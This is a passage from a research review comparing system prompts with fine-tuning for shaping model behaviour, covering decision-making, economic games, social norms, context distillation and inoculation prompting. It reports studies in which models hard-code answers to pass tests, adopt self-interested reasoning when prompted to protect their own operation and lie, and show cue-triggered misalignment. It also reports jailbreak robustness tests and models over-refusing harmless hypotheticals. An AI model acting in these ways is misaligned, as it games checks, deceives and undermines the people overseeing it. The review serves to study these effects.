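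The type of feedback may matter too. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with LoRA to write access policies from plain-language requirements, using about 5,400 scenarios and a program that checks whether a policy permits and denies the right requests. Supervised training was followed by reinforcement learning guided by the program's failed checks and counterexamples. On held-out scenarios, the trained model beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 by 13 and 16 percentage points, and the training also carried over to a separately built test set. The two larger models had only a prompt without examples, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do with the same feedback in their context.

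## Training on choices with stated costs and payoffs

Permission records specify which requests a model should allow. Other decision records instead give the cost of each possible mistake, so the right choice also depends on how likely the model thinks an event is. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained small models on such records and compared them with the same models under three prompts. They also removed some of the costs to test whether a model would decline to decide when it had no basis for a decision.

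### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose a model has to choose between ACT and HOLD, and acting is right only if a certain event is going to happen. Acting without need is a false positive and costs c_FP. Holding when the event does happen is a false negative and costs c_FN. If the model gives the event a probability of p, the expected costs are

acting: (1 − p) × c_FP

holding: p × c_FN

Acting costs no more than holding when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN. Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the model should act when p is at least

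p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

One case describes a 27-year-old student who passed none of nine courses in two semesters. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold p* is 100/1,100 = 0.091. A model that estimates a 20% chance of dropout should still intervene, because intervening has an expected cost of 80, compared with 200 for holding. If the two costs were swapped, p* would be 0.909, and a model that estimates an 85% chance should hold, at an expected cost of 85 instead of 150.

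Yamin and colleagues wrote each problem in eight ways, or framings, with different options and amounts but the same threshold, which the prompt never stated. For a threshold of 0.091, the framings are:

| Type of choice | One framing | A related framing |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Pay 100 for an intervention that averts a loss of 1,100 | Pay a premium of 100 to insure against a loss of 1,100 |
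| Bet or contract | Stake 100 to win 1,000 | Buy a contract for 100 that makes a profit of 1,000 |
| Certain or uncertain payment | Take a flat fee of 100, or 1,100 only if the event happens | Sell an asset for 100 now, or wait for 1,100 if the event happens |
| Ratio only | Missing the event costs 10 times as much as acting without need | Acting correctly earns 10 times as much as holding correctly |

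In the first row, someone who fails to act loses 1,100 but saves the payment of 100, so the net loss from the mistake is 1,000, as in the student case.

### Twenty subjects, six models and three prompts

The cases came from 20 public datasets on subjects such as credit card default, hospital readmission, machine failure and spam. Ten cases per subject, five pairs of costs, eight framings and two repeats gave 16,000 prompts for each way of prompting. Five subjects, including wildfires and heart disease, appeared only in the tests.

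Yamin and colleagues first asked each model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning any payoffs, and averaged the answers. In a new context, they then gave the model the same evidence together with the payoffs and asked for a probability and a decision. This let them measure separately whether a model changes its probability when only the stakes have changed and whether its choice contradicts the probability in the same reply. Neither measure depends on whether the probability is accurate, so a model that put the failing student's chance of dropping out at 5% and chose to hold would count as coherent.

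The six models were versions of Google's Gemma 4 with about 5, 8 and 12 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion. Yamin and colleagues trained them with QLoRA, using rank-16 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices. In the short-answer version, the target reply contained only the model's own earlier probability and the action that followed from it. The step-by-step version added the untrained model's reasoning about the evidence and a calculation written by a program. Both versions taught the decision rule without supplying better estimates.

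The untrained models received one of three prompts. The first allowed only a short answer. The second told the model to reason about the evidence, calculate the expected value of each option and choose the better one. The third added general guidance and worked examples with invented numbers. These prompts describe the task in much more detail than a simple instruction to think step by step.

### Step-by-step prompting on complete cases

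With the short-answer prompt, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted its stated probability, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Short-answer training reduced this error in every model, with both familiar and unfamiliar subjects and framings.

Prompting the larger models to calculate step by step removed most of the error without any training. With that prompt, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves in 5% to 8% of decisions. Step-by-step training lowered that to under 2% on familiar framings. The smaller models still made errors in 15% to 50% of decisions with either of the longer prompts, and training cut those rates several-fold.

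This pattern fits Petrov and colleagues' account, in which prompting can select a skill that a model already has, but it is hard to teach a new one that way. The larger models could already do the calculation once they could write it out. The experiment may understate what prompting can do for Qwen, because Yamin and colleagues switched off its built-in reasoning mode to score only the reasoning the prompt asked for.

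Training also made the stated probabilities more stable. After adjustment for random variation, mentioning the payoffs shifted them by 0.16 to 0.24 with the short-answer prompt, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 after short-answer training. In the largest Gemma and Qwen models, the step-by-step prompt kept probabilities about as stable as step-by-step training did.

### Payoffs in an unfamiliar form

The decision rule carried over well to new subjects. After short-answer training, five of the six models had an error on unfamiliar subjects within three percentage points of their error on familiar ones, and the sixth had a lower error on unfamiliar subjects. A model trained on student dropouts and bank loans could therefore apply the rule to wildfires.

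New framings caused more errors. Yamin and colleagues left two framings out of the training data, in eight different combinations, and trained a separate adapter for each combination. Half of the combinations removed a related pair, such as betting and trading, and the others kept one of each pair. Errors rose in both cases, but more when the whole pair was missing. In that case, short-answer adapters contradicted the model's stated probability in 16% to 43% of decisions.

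Three of the models, the 8-billion-parameter Gemma and the two larger Qwen models, did worse on these unfamiliar payoff structures after step-by-step training than with the step-by-step prompt alone. A developer who expects new kinds of payoff might therefore do better to prompt a capable model to calculate than to train it.

A likely reason is that each training target contained a calculation specific to its framing. Suppose a model has learned from insurance problems to compare a guaranteed payment with the probability of a loss times its size. It is then offered a bet that pays a profit of 100 on a stake of 100, and it estimates a 70% chance of winning. The bet's expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, so the model should take it. If it uses the insurance calculation, it compares 100 with 0.7 × 100 = 70 and rejects the bet, because that calculation counts the stake as lost even when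 the bet wins.

### Declining to decide when a cost is missing

If a prompt leaves out one of the two costs, no threshold exists and neither choice is justified. To test whether models detect this, Yamin and colleagues replaced the sentence giving a cost with an irrelevant one of similar length. In the student case, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes.

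The model had to give a probability and label each problem as missing the false positive cost, missing the false negative cost, missing both, or having enough information. It was supposed to make a decision only when there was enough information, which was the case for half of the test. The guidance in the longest prompt now worked through all four possibilities for one invented problem.

| Method | Correct labels across the six models |
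|---|---|
| Short-answer prompt | 11% to 43% |
| Step-by-step prompts, with or without the worked example | At most 87% |
| Short-answer training | 85% for the smallest Gemma, 93% to 99.7% for the others |
| Step-by-step training | 59% to 93% |

Training clearly outperformed prompting on this task, even when the prompts described the task in detail. With the best prompt, the model mislabelled at least 13% of cases, compared with about 0.3% with the best adapter. Of the study's results, this one most resembles a refusal, because the model has to withhold an answer it could easily give.

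Failing to notice missing costs can't fully explain the very low scores under the short-answer prompt, because a model that always answered "enough information" would have been right half the time. Models that scored 11% to 43% must also have mislabelled complete cases or failed to give a usable label. The labels used the terms "false positives" and "false negatives", so some of the benefit of training may have come from teaching small models what the labels meant. A prompt in plainer words might have produced some of the same improvement.

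The trained skill may also be narrower than it appears from the scores. In all eight framings, the sentence giving the false positive cost begins "If the event does not occur", and the one giving the false negative cost begins "If the event occurs". None of the irrelevant replacements contains either phrase, so a program that searched for the two phrases would label every case correctly, including those in framings kept out of training. The test would need to state the costs in new wording to show that a model has learned which information a decision needs.

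The prompt also included an explicit question about whether there was enough information. A test of default behaviour would omit that question and check whether the model still declined to choose.

### Sending each case to one of two adapters

Training the models to recognise missing costs made them worse at using costs when none were missing. After short-answer training on the four labels, they contradicted their own probability in 12% to 27% of complete cases. For all but the two smallest models, this was a higher rate than the untrained model had with the step-by-step prompt. Step-by-step training on the four labels usually produced even higher error rates, up to 50%.

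Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two adapters. The short-answer adapter first checks for missing costs. If it finds any, it reports them and stops. Otherwise, the system passes the case to the step-by-step adapter, which was trained only on complete cases and makes the decision. This second adapter had an error rate of 2% to 18% on the cases it received.

A reply counted as fully correct if it had the right label and, in complete cases, the right decision. The prompted models scored about 70% at best, and short-answer training scored 78% to 94%. The combined system beat both for five of the six models, scoring 88% to 99%. For the smallest Gemma, it came within two points of short-answer training.

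The larger models may not need the second adapter. Complete cases made up half the test, so the untrained models' 5% to 8% error with step-by-step prompting would add only about three or four points to the overall error. A server could run the first adapter, switch it off and then prompt the original model to calculate. Yamin and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Teaching a model how much risk to accept

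People facing the same costs and probabilities may choose differently because they differ in how much risk they want to take. An even chance of winning 100 or 200 pays 150 on average. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the money would value that chance at only about 141, so they would prefer a certain 145. A formula that relates money to satisfaction is called a utility function, and a developer might want a financial assistant to follow its client's.

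Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found that prompts could greatly change a model's attitude to risk but not set it precisely. On a 13-question survey, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 by default, 44.6 with a prompt that encouraged risk-taking and 15.9 with one that encouraged caution. But up to 40 worked examples did not help models match the lottery choices implied by a specified utility function.

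They then trained models with LoRA on choices generated by six utility functions, using either SFT or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the right answer over the wrong one. On new lotteries, the models agreed with the target in 58% to 97% of choices after SFT and 85% to 98% after DPO, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model had to infer a formula from a few example choices in the prompt, which is hard even for a person. A prompt that stated the formula and asked for the calculation would be a better comparison. The learned preference stayed mostly within finance. On a questionnaire covering five kinds of risk, the trained models differed most on financial risks and much less on health, ethical, recreational and social ones.

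Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found that fine-tuning could give a model a chosen attitude to risk. All 12 models they tested were risk-averse by default, but to different degrees, and the estimates changed with the wording of the prompt. Both studies show that prompts affect these preferences, and both provide evidence that training can match a specified target more closely.

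### GPT-4o's default cooperation

Payoffs are harder to weigh when they depend on another player. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, using GPT-4o and three games from experimental economics. In their prisoner's dilemma, the first player cooperates or defects, and the second player sees that choice before choosing. In one version, each player gets 75 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 90 and the other gets 10.

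A player who moves first can gain by cooperating if the other player is likely to cooperate in return. After a cooperative first move, the second player earns more by defecting (90 points) than by cooperating (75 points). GPT-4o cooperated in 97% of its first moves and in 98% of its second moves after the other player had cooperated, compared with 30% and 31% for people. GPT-4o's first-move rate stayed between 94% and 100% across six sets of payoffs, while the human rate ranged from 18% to 43%.

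GPT-4o cooperated even though the system prompt told it to make decisions that would maximise its points, so its cooperation was a default that persisted despite an instruction against it. But other parts of its behaviour depended heavily on wording. When Lu, Dhanda and colleagues replaced their prompt with the original instructions given to human players, GPT-4o's cooperation after the other player had defected rose from 2% to 95%.

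Also, not every language model cooperates by default. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, cooperated in at most 2% of prisoner's dilemma decisions under the same prompt. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found a similar split in choices between risky options. Reasoning models tended to choose the option with the highest expected payoff, while conversational models responded more to how the prompt presented the options.

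### Two utility functions and 400 games

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to follow different utility functions. The "rational" agent maximises its own expected payoff. The "moral" agent also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does, an idea taken from the philosopher Immanuel Kant:

rational utility = own expected payoff

moral utility = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × payoff if both players used the same strategy

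They set κ to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. Both agents assume that other players cooperate in 33% of first moves, 28% of second moves after cooperation and 11% of second moves after defection. The table applies the formulas to the game described above, with an equal chance of moving first or second.

| Strategy | Own expected payoff | Payoff if both players used it | Moral utility |
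|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 43.2 | 30 | 36.6 |
| Cooperate unless the other player defects | 36.5 | 75 | 55.8 |

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues generated 400 prisoner's dilemmas for a rational agent and 400 for a moral agent, all with different payoffs. The rational agent should always defect, and the moral agent should cooperate unless the other player defects. Each training example contained the game, a worked calculation and the best strategy. The researchers chose most of the games so that other motives, such as generosity or dislike of inequality, would have led to a different strategy. They then trained GPT-4o on the examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

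For the prompting comparison, the researchers added one of two short personas to the original model's system prompt. In one, they told the model to be purely self-interested and earn as many points as possible. In the other, they told it to consider both its own points and whether its action would lead to good outcomes if the other player did the same.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the tests included two games that were not in the training data. In the trust game, the first player can invest money with the second, who receives a larger sum and decides whether to return some of it. In the ultimatum game, the first player offers an equal or unequal split, and both players get only 10 points if the second player rejects it. The table shows how often each player made the choice described.

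| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interest prompt | Rational agent | Moral prompt | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | 30% | 97% | 66% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 100% | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| Cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% | 34% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Invest | 44% | 97% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Return money | 33% | 95% | 97% | 55% | 99% | 88% |
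| Offer an equal split | 51% | 96% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 95% | 56% | 52% | 49% |

The self-interest prompt failed. It made GPT-4o less likely to cooperate when moving first, but when moving second, the model still cooperated every time the other player had cooperated. It also cooperated more often after defection, which costs points. Training eliminated cooperation on the second move.

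The moral prompt did much better. Its averages were close to those of the fine-tuned moral agent in all three games, including the fall in accepted splits from 92% to about 50%. The prompted and fine-tuned models responded differently to particular payoffs, but the averages are little evidence that training achieved something the moral prompt could not.

### Where the fine-tuned agents missed their targets

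Lu, Dhanda and colleagues conclude that prompting mainly changed surface behaviour, while fine-tuning gave the agents more coherent preferences. But the agents were still far from consistent. The rational agent always cooperated first, even though defecting would have been better in five of the six test games under the assumptions used to train it. The researchers suggest that the training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was the best choice.

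In the ultimatum game, a self-interested player should accept every offer, because rejection always pays less. Fine-tuning the model for self-interest instead lowered its acceptance rate from 92% to 56%. The moral agent also departed from its formula. According to Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, a player with Kantian preferences would propose an unequal split and accept any offer, but the agent always proposed an equal split and rejected about half of the unequal offers.

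The wording of the prompt still mattered after training. Without the cues about the agent's identity, the rational agent returned money in 9% of trust games instead of 55%. The lower rate is closer to what self-interest predicts, but the drop is large for an agent meant to have stable preferences.

The failure of the self-interest prompt shows only that a few prompts did not work, which is the weakest of the three senses of "cannot". The training examples included the assumptions about other players, the full calculation and the answer, but the persona prompts included none of these. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues also limited replies to 20 characters and discarded those that began with reasoning, so the prompted model could not write out a calculation. In Yamin and colleagues' experiment, the larger models' success depended on having room to do so.

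Lu, Dhanda and colleagues acknowledge that detailed instructions or examples might produce the desired behaviour, but object that such a prompt would put the decision rule in the context instead of giving the model a preference of its own. This distinction is reasonable if a developer wants one agent for many settings, but it is irrelevant to whether a prompt can change what the model does. Training on one game did not produce a general preference either, as the agents' mistakes in the ultimatum game show.

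### Moral dilemmas and prices

To test the agents on questions further from their training data, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues asked about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. In early tests, the models often refused to answer. The researchers added a system prompt explaining that the study was hypothetical and that nobody would be harmed, and this let the experiment go ahead. They added it only as a practical step and give no refusal rates, but it is an example of a short prompt reducing refusals of a harmless request.

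All three versions of GPT-4o answered that the car should save more lives. They gave different ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, for willingness to buy such a car.

| Passenger travelling with the buyer | GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 65.8 | 20.0 | 65.9 |
| Coworker | 71.4 | 87.5 | 67.0 |

The moral agent's answers are nearly the same as the original model's, so they are weak evidence that its training carried over. The rational agent's answers changed much more. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the agent was less willing to risk a family member. But a self-interested buyer should then prefer a car that protects its passengers, and the agent's willingness to buy such a car was 0 with a family member and 1.4 with a coworker.

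In the other test, two copies of an agent set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, and the other also encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The table shows average prices in the last 20 rounds of three runs.

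| Agents | Profit prompt | Competitive prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 | 0.31 |
| Rational | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.25 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 | 0.20 |

Fine-tuning lowered prices under both prompts and made the agents less sensitive to the prompt's wording. Changing the prompt still moved prices by 0.20 to 0.31, while changing the model moved them by at most 0.20. A company worried about its pricing agents colluding could therefore gain a lot by rewriting the prompt, although both effects are rough estimates based on three runs per condition.

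### Effects on adversarial requests and false refusals

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model on StrongREJECT, a safety test unrelated to games that combines harmful requests with known techniques for getting around refusals. They measured goodness@0.1, the model's average safety against the most effective 10% of techniques for each request. If a model replies safely to 18 of 20 versions of a request and gives fully harmful replies to the other two, its average safety is 0.9 but its goodness@0.1 is 0.

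The fine-tuned model scored 0.84, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It also answered 96% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 92% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy on factual questions barely changed, at 37% compared with 36%. Taken at face value, these results mean that training on 400 examples about the prisoner's dilemma made GPT-4o much harder to manipulate without making it refuse more harmless requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect in open-weight models, where training on 100 harmless examples could remove most refusals.

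If the result is right, it is strong evidence that decision data can change safety behaviour, but there are several reasons for caution. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues do not say whether they tested the rational or the moral agent, which have different objectives. They describe a sample of 500 harmless XSTest prompts, but XSTest has only 250 harmless ones, so some prompts must have been repeated, taken from elsewhere or wrongly counted as harmless. They also report an improvement of 8 percentage points on XSTest, but their own scores differ by 4.

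The baselines may not come from the same test runs either. Some of the comparison scores are identical to those OpenAI (2024) published in its *o1 System Card*. For example, both documents give o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, 42% on the factual questions. If Lu, Dhanda and colleagues took some baselines from published results, differences in graders or samples could explain part of a gap. The rise from 0.22 to 0.84 is too large to be chance in a sample of 100 requests, but a different selection of techniques could change the score considerably.

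Even if the improvement is real, the economic preferences may not have caused it. Every training example showed careful reasoning before an answer, and o1's high score suggests that reasoning helps a model resist manipulation. Training GPT-4o on 400 ordinary arithmetic problems with worked solutions would test this explanation. The fine-tuned model might also have answered some strange adversarial prompts with irrelevant analysis, which a grader looking for harmful content would presumably count as safe.

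Lu, Dhanda and colleagues did not run StrongREJECT with either persona prompt or with an instruction to consider possible harm before replying, so their results do not show how fine-tuning compares with prompting on this test. They also did not report how often the fine-tuned model refused plainly worded harmful requests, which would be the most direct measure of its default refusal behaviour. GPT-4o already handled such requests well, avoiding unsafe replies 99% of the time on OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests, so training on game data could hardly have improved that default and could more easily have damaged it.

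## When a prompt and a fine-tuned adapter pull in different directions

A system prompt may call for different behaviour from what a model was fine-tuned to produce. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) created this conflict deliberately by training adapters on data that followed or broke social norms, then testing them under system prompts that called for honesty or loyalty.

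### Norm-breaking training under three system prompts

The training data came from Social Chemistry 101, a public dataset of everyday situations, each with a rule of thumb and a matching action. Nguyen and colleagues used 2,894 records about fairness and cheating and had GPT-5-mini expand each situation into a story of about 250 words. For the norm-breaking version, GPT-5-mini also replaced the rule and action with cynical ones based on treating other people as hostile and protecting the speaker's reputation. In an invented example where someone breaks a friend's camera, the norm-following rule might be to admit it, while the norm-breaking rule might be to admit nothing that could invite criticism.

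The researchers trained a separate rank-4 LoRA adapter on each kind of data for Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B, using at most 300 steps and a low learning rate. They then gave each model 100 dilemmas based on two stories. In one, an AI assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner, such as a hidden addiction. In the other, an administrative system finds that favouritism decided who was selected. The model had to choose whether to conceal or reveal the information, and give a reason.

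A neutral system prompt asked the model only for its choice and reason. A positive one told it to put truth and fairness above secrecy. A negative one told it to protect its user and its own continued operation, and to lie if necessary. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of the reasons into rule-following, moral principle, self-interest and confusion, without knowing which version had written which reply.

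Under the neutral prompt, the original Llama cited rules in 40% of its replies and moral principles in another 40%, which leaves about 20% for self-interest. Norm-breaking training raised self-interest to 85%. Under the positive prompt, every version of Llama, including the norm-breaking one, cited moral principles in all of its replies. Under the negative prompt, the original model cited self-interest in 85% of its replies without fine-tuning.

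We can roughly compare these effects with the softmax calculation from the bank example if we treat each reply as a choice between self-interest and any other reason. The adapter and the negative prompt each shifted the gap between the two scores by 3.1, the amount needed to go from 20% to 85%. Bringing the norm-breaking model from 85% to below 5% requires a shift of at least 4.7 in the other direction, so the positive prompt more than cancelled the adapter.

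These percentages rest on few replies. The researchers coded 180 replies per model across nine combinations of training and prompt, or about 20 for each combination. The 85% is therefore about 17 replies, and the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 95%. Even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 84%. The large shifts are still too big to be chance, but smaller differences are not informative. For example, the norm-following Llama still cited rules in 15% of its replies under the negative prompt, which is only about three replies.

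Qwen changed less with training. After norm-breaking training, about 70% of its reasons under the neutral prompt were still moral, but the negative prompt shifted all three versions to self-interested reasons. A few sentences of instruction changed its reasons more than fine-tuning did. Pixtral gave self-interested reasons about 65% of the time after norm-breaking training. However, about 55% of the original model's replies were confused or contradictory, so its results are weak evidence about either method.

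A larger test confirms that the training changed the models' defaults. Nguyen and colleagues gave each version 1,819 new situations and asked it to write its own rule and action. After norm-breaking training, the share of answers that a judge model rated as agreeing with the original norm fell from 91.5% to 36.4% in Llama and from 95.1% to 49.7% in Qwen. Norm-following training also lowered the share, to about 83% in both models. This test used no positive or negative prompts, so the evidence that prompts can override the adapters comes only from the dilemmas.

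### Reasons are not actions

The 100% result may partly reflect copying. The positive prompt mentions justice, fairness and honesty, and the coding guide lists justice, fairness and truth as signs of moral reasoning. The negative prompt mentions self-preservation and protecting the user, which match the guide's signs of self-interest. A model that just repeated its system prompt would have produced much the same results. The training data had a similar effect on vocabulary. "Reputation" appears 1,303 times in the norm-breaking records and hardly ever in the others, and "protect reputation" became a typical phrase in the trained models' output.

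The categories also overlap. Under the guide, an appeal to confidentiality counts as rule-following. But in one published example, the original Qwen refused to reveal executives' interference because doing so would breach confidentiality, and the researchers labelled this reason self-interest.

Nguyen and colleagues do not report how often each version concealed or revealed the information under each prompt. In two published examples, norm-breaking training changed Llama's choice from revealing to concealing, while Qwen concealed the information with or without that training. In one reply, Pixtral chose to lie and then wrote that telling the truth would be better. A change in a model's stated reasons is therefore weak evidence that its behaviour changed.

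Neither choice was a refusal, and it is debatable which one was safer. Nguyen and colleagues describe confidentiality as the safety goal when they introduce the dilemmas, but treat openness as the safe default when they discuss Llama's results. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how prompts and adapters interact than about safety training. The adapters were also small and lightly trained, and a prompt might have had more difficulty overriding adapters trained for longer at a higher rank.

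### Training a prompt into the weights

Fine-tuning can also make a prompt's effect permanent. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) introduced a method for this called context distillation. The researchers had a long prompt that made a model more helpful, honest and harmless, but took up space in the context and had to be processed every time. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), the prompt contained fourteen conversations in which the assistant behaved as they wanted.

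Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from prompting the model with it. Askell and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on a text makes the model more likely to produce similar text, whereas prompting makes it predict what would come after that text. A model fine-tuned on fourteen conversations might start writing conversations like them. Context distillation instead trains the model to respond as if it had just read them.

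*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) writes the loss in this form, where *t* is the prompt, *x* an input and *y* the continuation:

L = average over *x* of KL( p_original(*y* | *t*, *x*) ‖ p_new(*y* | *x*) )

For a single token, KL is the sum of p log(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is the original model's probability with the prompt and q is the new model's probability without it. Suppose the only options are "refuse" and "comply", and the prompt raises the probability of "refuse" from 0.3 to 0.9. At the start of training, the loss is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7), which is about 0.79. When the new model reaches 0.8 without the prompt, the loss is about 0.04, and at 0.9 it is zero. Ordinary fine-tuning on a single refusal would keep pushing the probability of "refuse" towards 1.

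Bai and colleagues (2022) describe doing this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They put the prompt in front of passages of text, half from the pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They ran the result through a 52-billion-parameter model and stored its 50 most probable tokens, with their probabilities, at each position after the prompt. They then trained models of several sizes to match those probabilities without the prompt.

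*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell et al., 2022) extended the method to detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher reads a fuller prompt. In one version, the teacher writes out its reasoning before answering, and the student learns to give only the final answer.

Context distillation weakens the claim that fine-tuning changes defaults in ways that prompting cannot. The model learns behaviour that a prompt had already produced, and training only makes that behaviour last without the prompt. The same is true of training on OpenAI's supervised examples for deliberative alignment.

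An adapter may produce behaviour that no prompt can, as Petrov and colleagues' toy models suggest. A model distilled from a prompted one may also behave differently from it on inputs unlike the training data, because the loss measures the difference between them only on the training inputs.

### Safety prompts during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data usually includes a prompt, and the choice of prompt affects which default the model learns. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this by training two versions of Llama-2-7B-chat on school mathematics problems, one with a plain chat format and the other with Meta's recommended safety prompt in front of every problem. They tested both versions with and without the safety prompt on 400 direct harmful requests, counting a reply as harmful only if a GPT-4 judge gave it the highest of five harm scores.

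| Training | Harmful replies, plain format | Harmful replies, safety prompt | Maths accuracy, plain format | Maths accuracy, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75% | 0.00% | 20.3% | 6.5% |
| Plain format | 11.00% | 1.08% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% | 31.6% | 33.5% |

Using the safety prompt both in training and afterwards gave the worst result, 18.08%. The model trained with the safety prompt was safer without it, so training had reversed the prompt's effect. This is probably because every training example paired the safety prompt with a direct answer to a mathematics problem, which taught the model to answer whenever it saw the prompt.

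Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is in use. In Llama, this kept harmful replies to about 1% and preserved most of the gain in mathematics. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4.5% of replies were harmful, compared with 27.0% when the safety prompt was present during both fine-tuning and use. Models fine-tuned with one safety prompt and used with a differently worded one were still noticeably less safe, so the association they had learned was not limited to the prompt's exact words.

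The recommendation to use the safety prompt only after training still helped when the training data included refusals. Lyu and colleagues added Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples to the mathematics data, which nearly eliminated harmful replies to direct requests. They then tried 100 harmful requests that began like mathematics problems. With the safety prompt in both training and use, adding the safety examples reduced harmful replies from 38% to 12%. With the prompt only after training, the rate was 5% without the examples and 4% with them.

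When comparing prompting with fine-tuning, a researcher who trains and tests with the same system prompt may blame fine-tuning for damage that a different choice of prompt would largely have prevented. The plain-format version of Llama became less safe by default, but a prompt could still restore most of the lost refusals.

### Asking for unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting uses the same principle: developers add a prompt requesting an unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then remove it after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated this by training a model on replies written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model mostly learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English.

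The loss function may explain this. If the target reply is "AGUA" and the model's most likely reply is "Water", training pushes it towards both Spanish and capitals. If the prompt tells the model to speak Spanish, "Agua" is already the likely reply, so most of the remaining error comes from the capitals. Tan and colleagues tracked token probabilities during training and found a pattern consistent with this explanation. English replies in capitals became much more probable, while the probability of ordinary Spanish replies soon stopped rising.

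The table shows how often each trained version of Qwen2.5-7B expressed only one of the two traits when tested with two neutral prompts it had not seen in training.

| Request in the training prompt | Neutral prompt in use | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak Spanish | Helpful assistant | 35% | 4% |
| Speak Spanish | Helpful assistant, be concise | 75% | 0% |
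| Write in capitals | Helpful assistant | 0% | 100% |
| Write in capitals | Helpful assistant, be concise | 0% | 96% |

The training prompt therefore strongly affected the new default, though adding two words to the later prompt more than doubled one of the rates. The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three such datasets. The resulting models gave far fewer harmful answers by default but still wrote insecure code, which the prompt had not specifically requested. Prompts containing the word "malicious" worked much better than "You are evil."

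Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four other kinds of flawed data. In one test, they trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. Adding a request for such solutions to the training prompts made the model hard-code fewer answers and solve more problems properly once they removed the request. Two of the four prompts produced a model that programmed better than the original, although every training solution was hard-coded. In these experiments, inoculation generally worked better than Lyu and colleagues' approach of adding a corrective instruction only after training. But Lyu and colleagues designed theirs for harmless data, not for data that demonstrates the fault.

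Prompts that strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training usually prevented the model from learning it as a default when they were used during training. Across four comparisons, the correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. Qwen-2-7B was an exception, because none of the prompts made it cheat before training, but several still prevented it from learning to cheat by default. In a mathematics task, training with "Behave as if the above solution is correct" greatly reduced the model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

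### Behaviour that returns with a cue

Inoculation makes a behaviour less common by default but doesn't necessarily remove it. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are evil" easily brought harmful answers back and, more surprisingly, that "You write secure code" had some of the same effect. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more willing to follow explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour.

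Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, measured how strong this effect can be. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without an inoculation prompt during training, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of replies when asked for its name in that format. They then repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the system prompt. Nine of the ten models trained this way almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested without a system prompt, but almost always did when tested with the training prompt.

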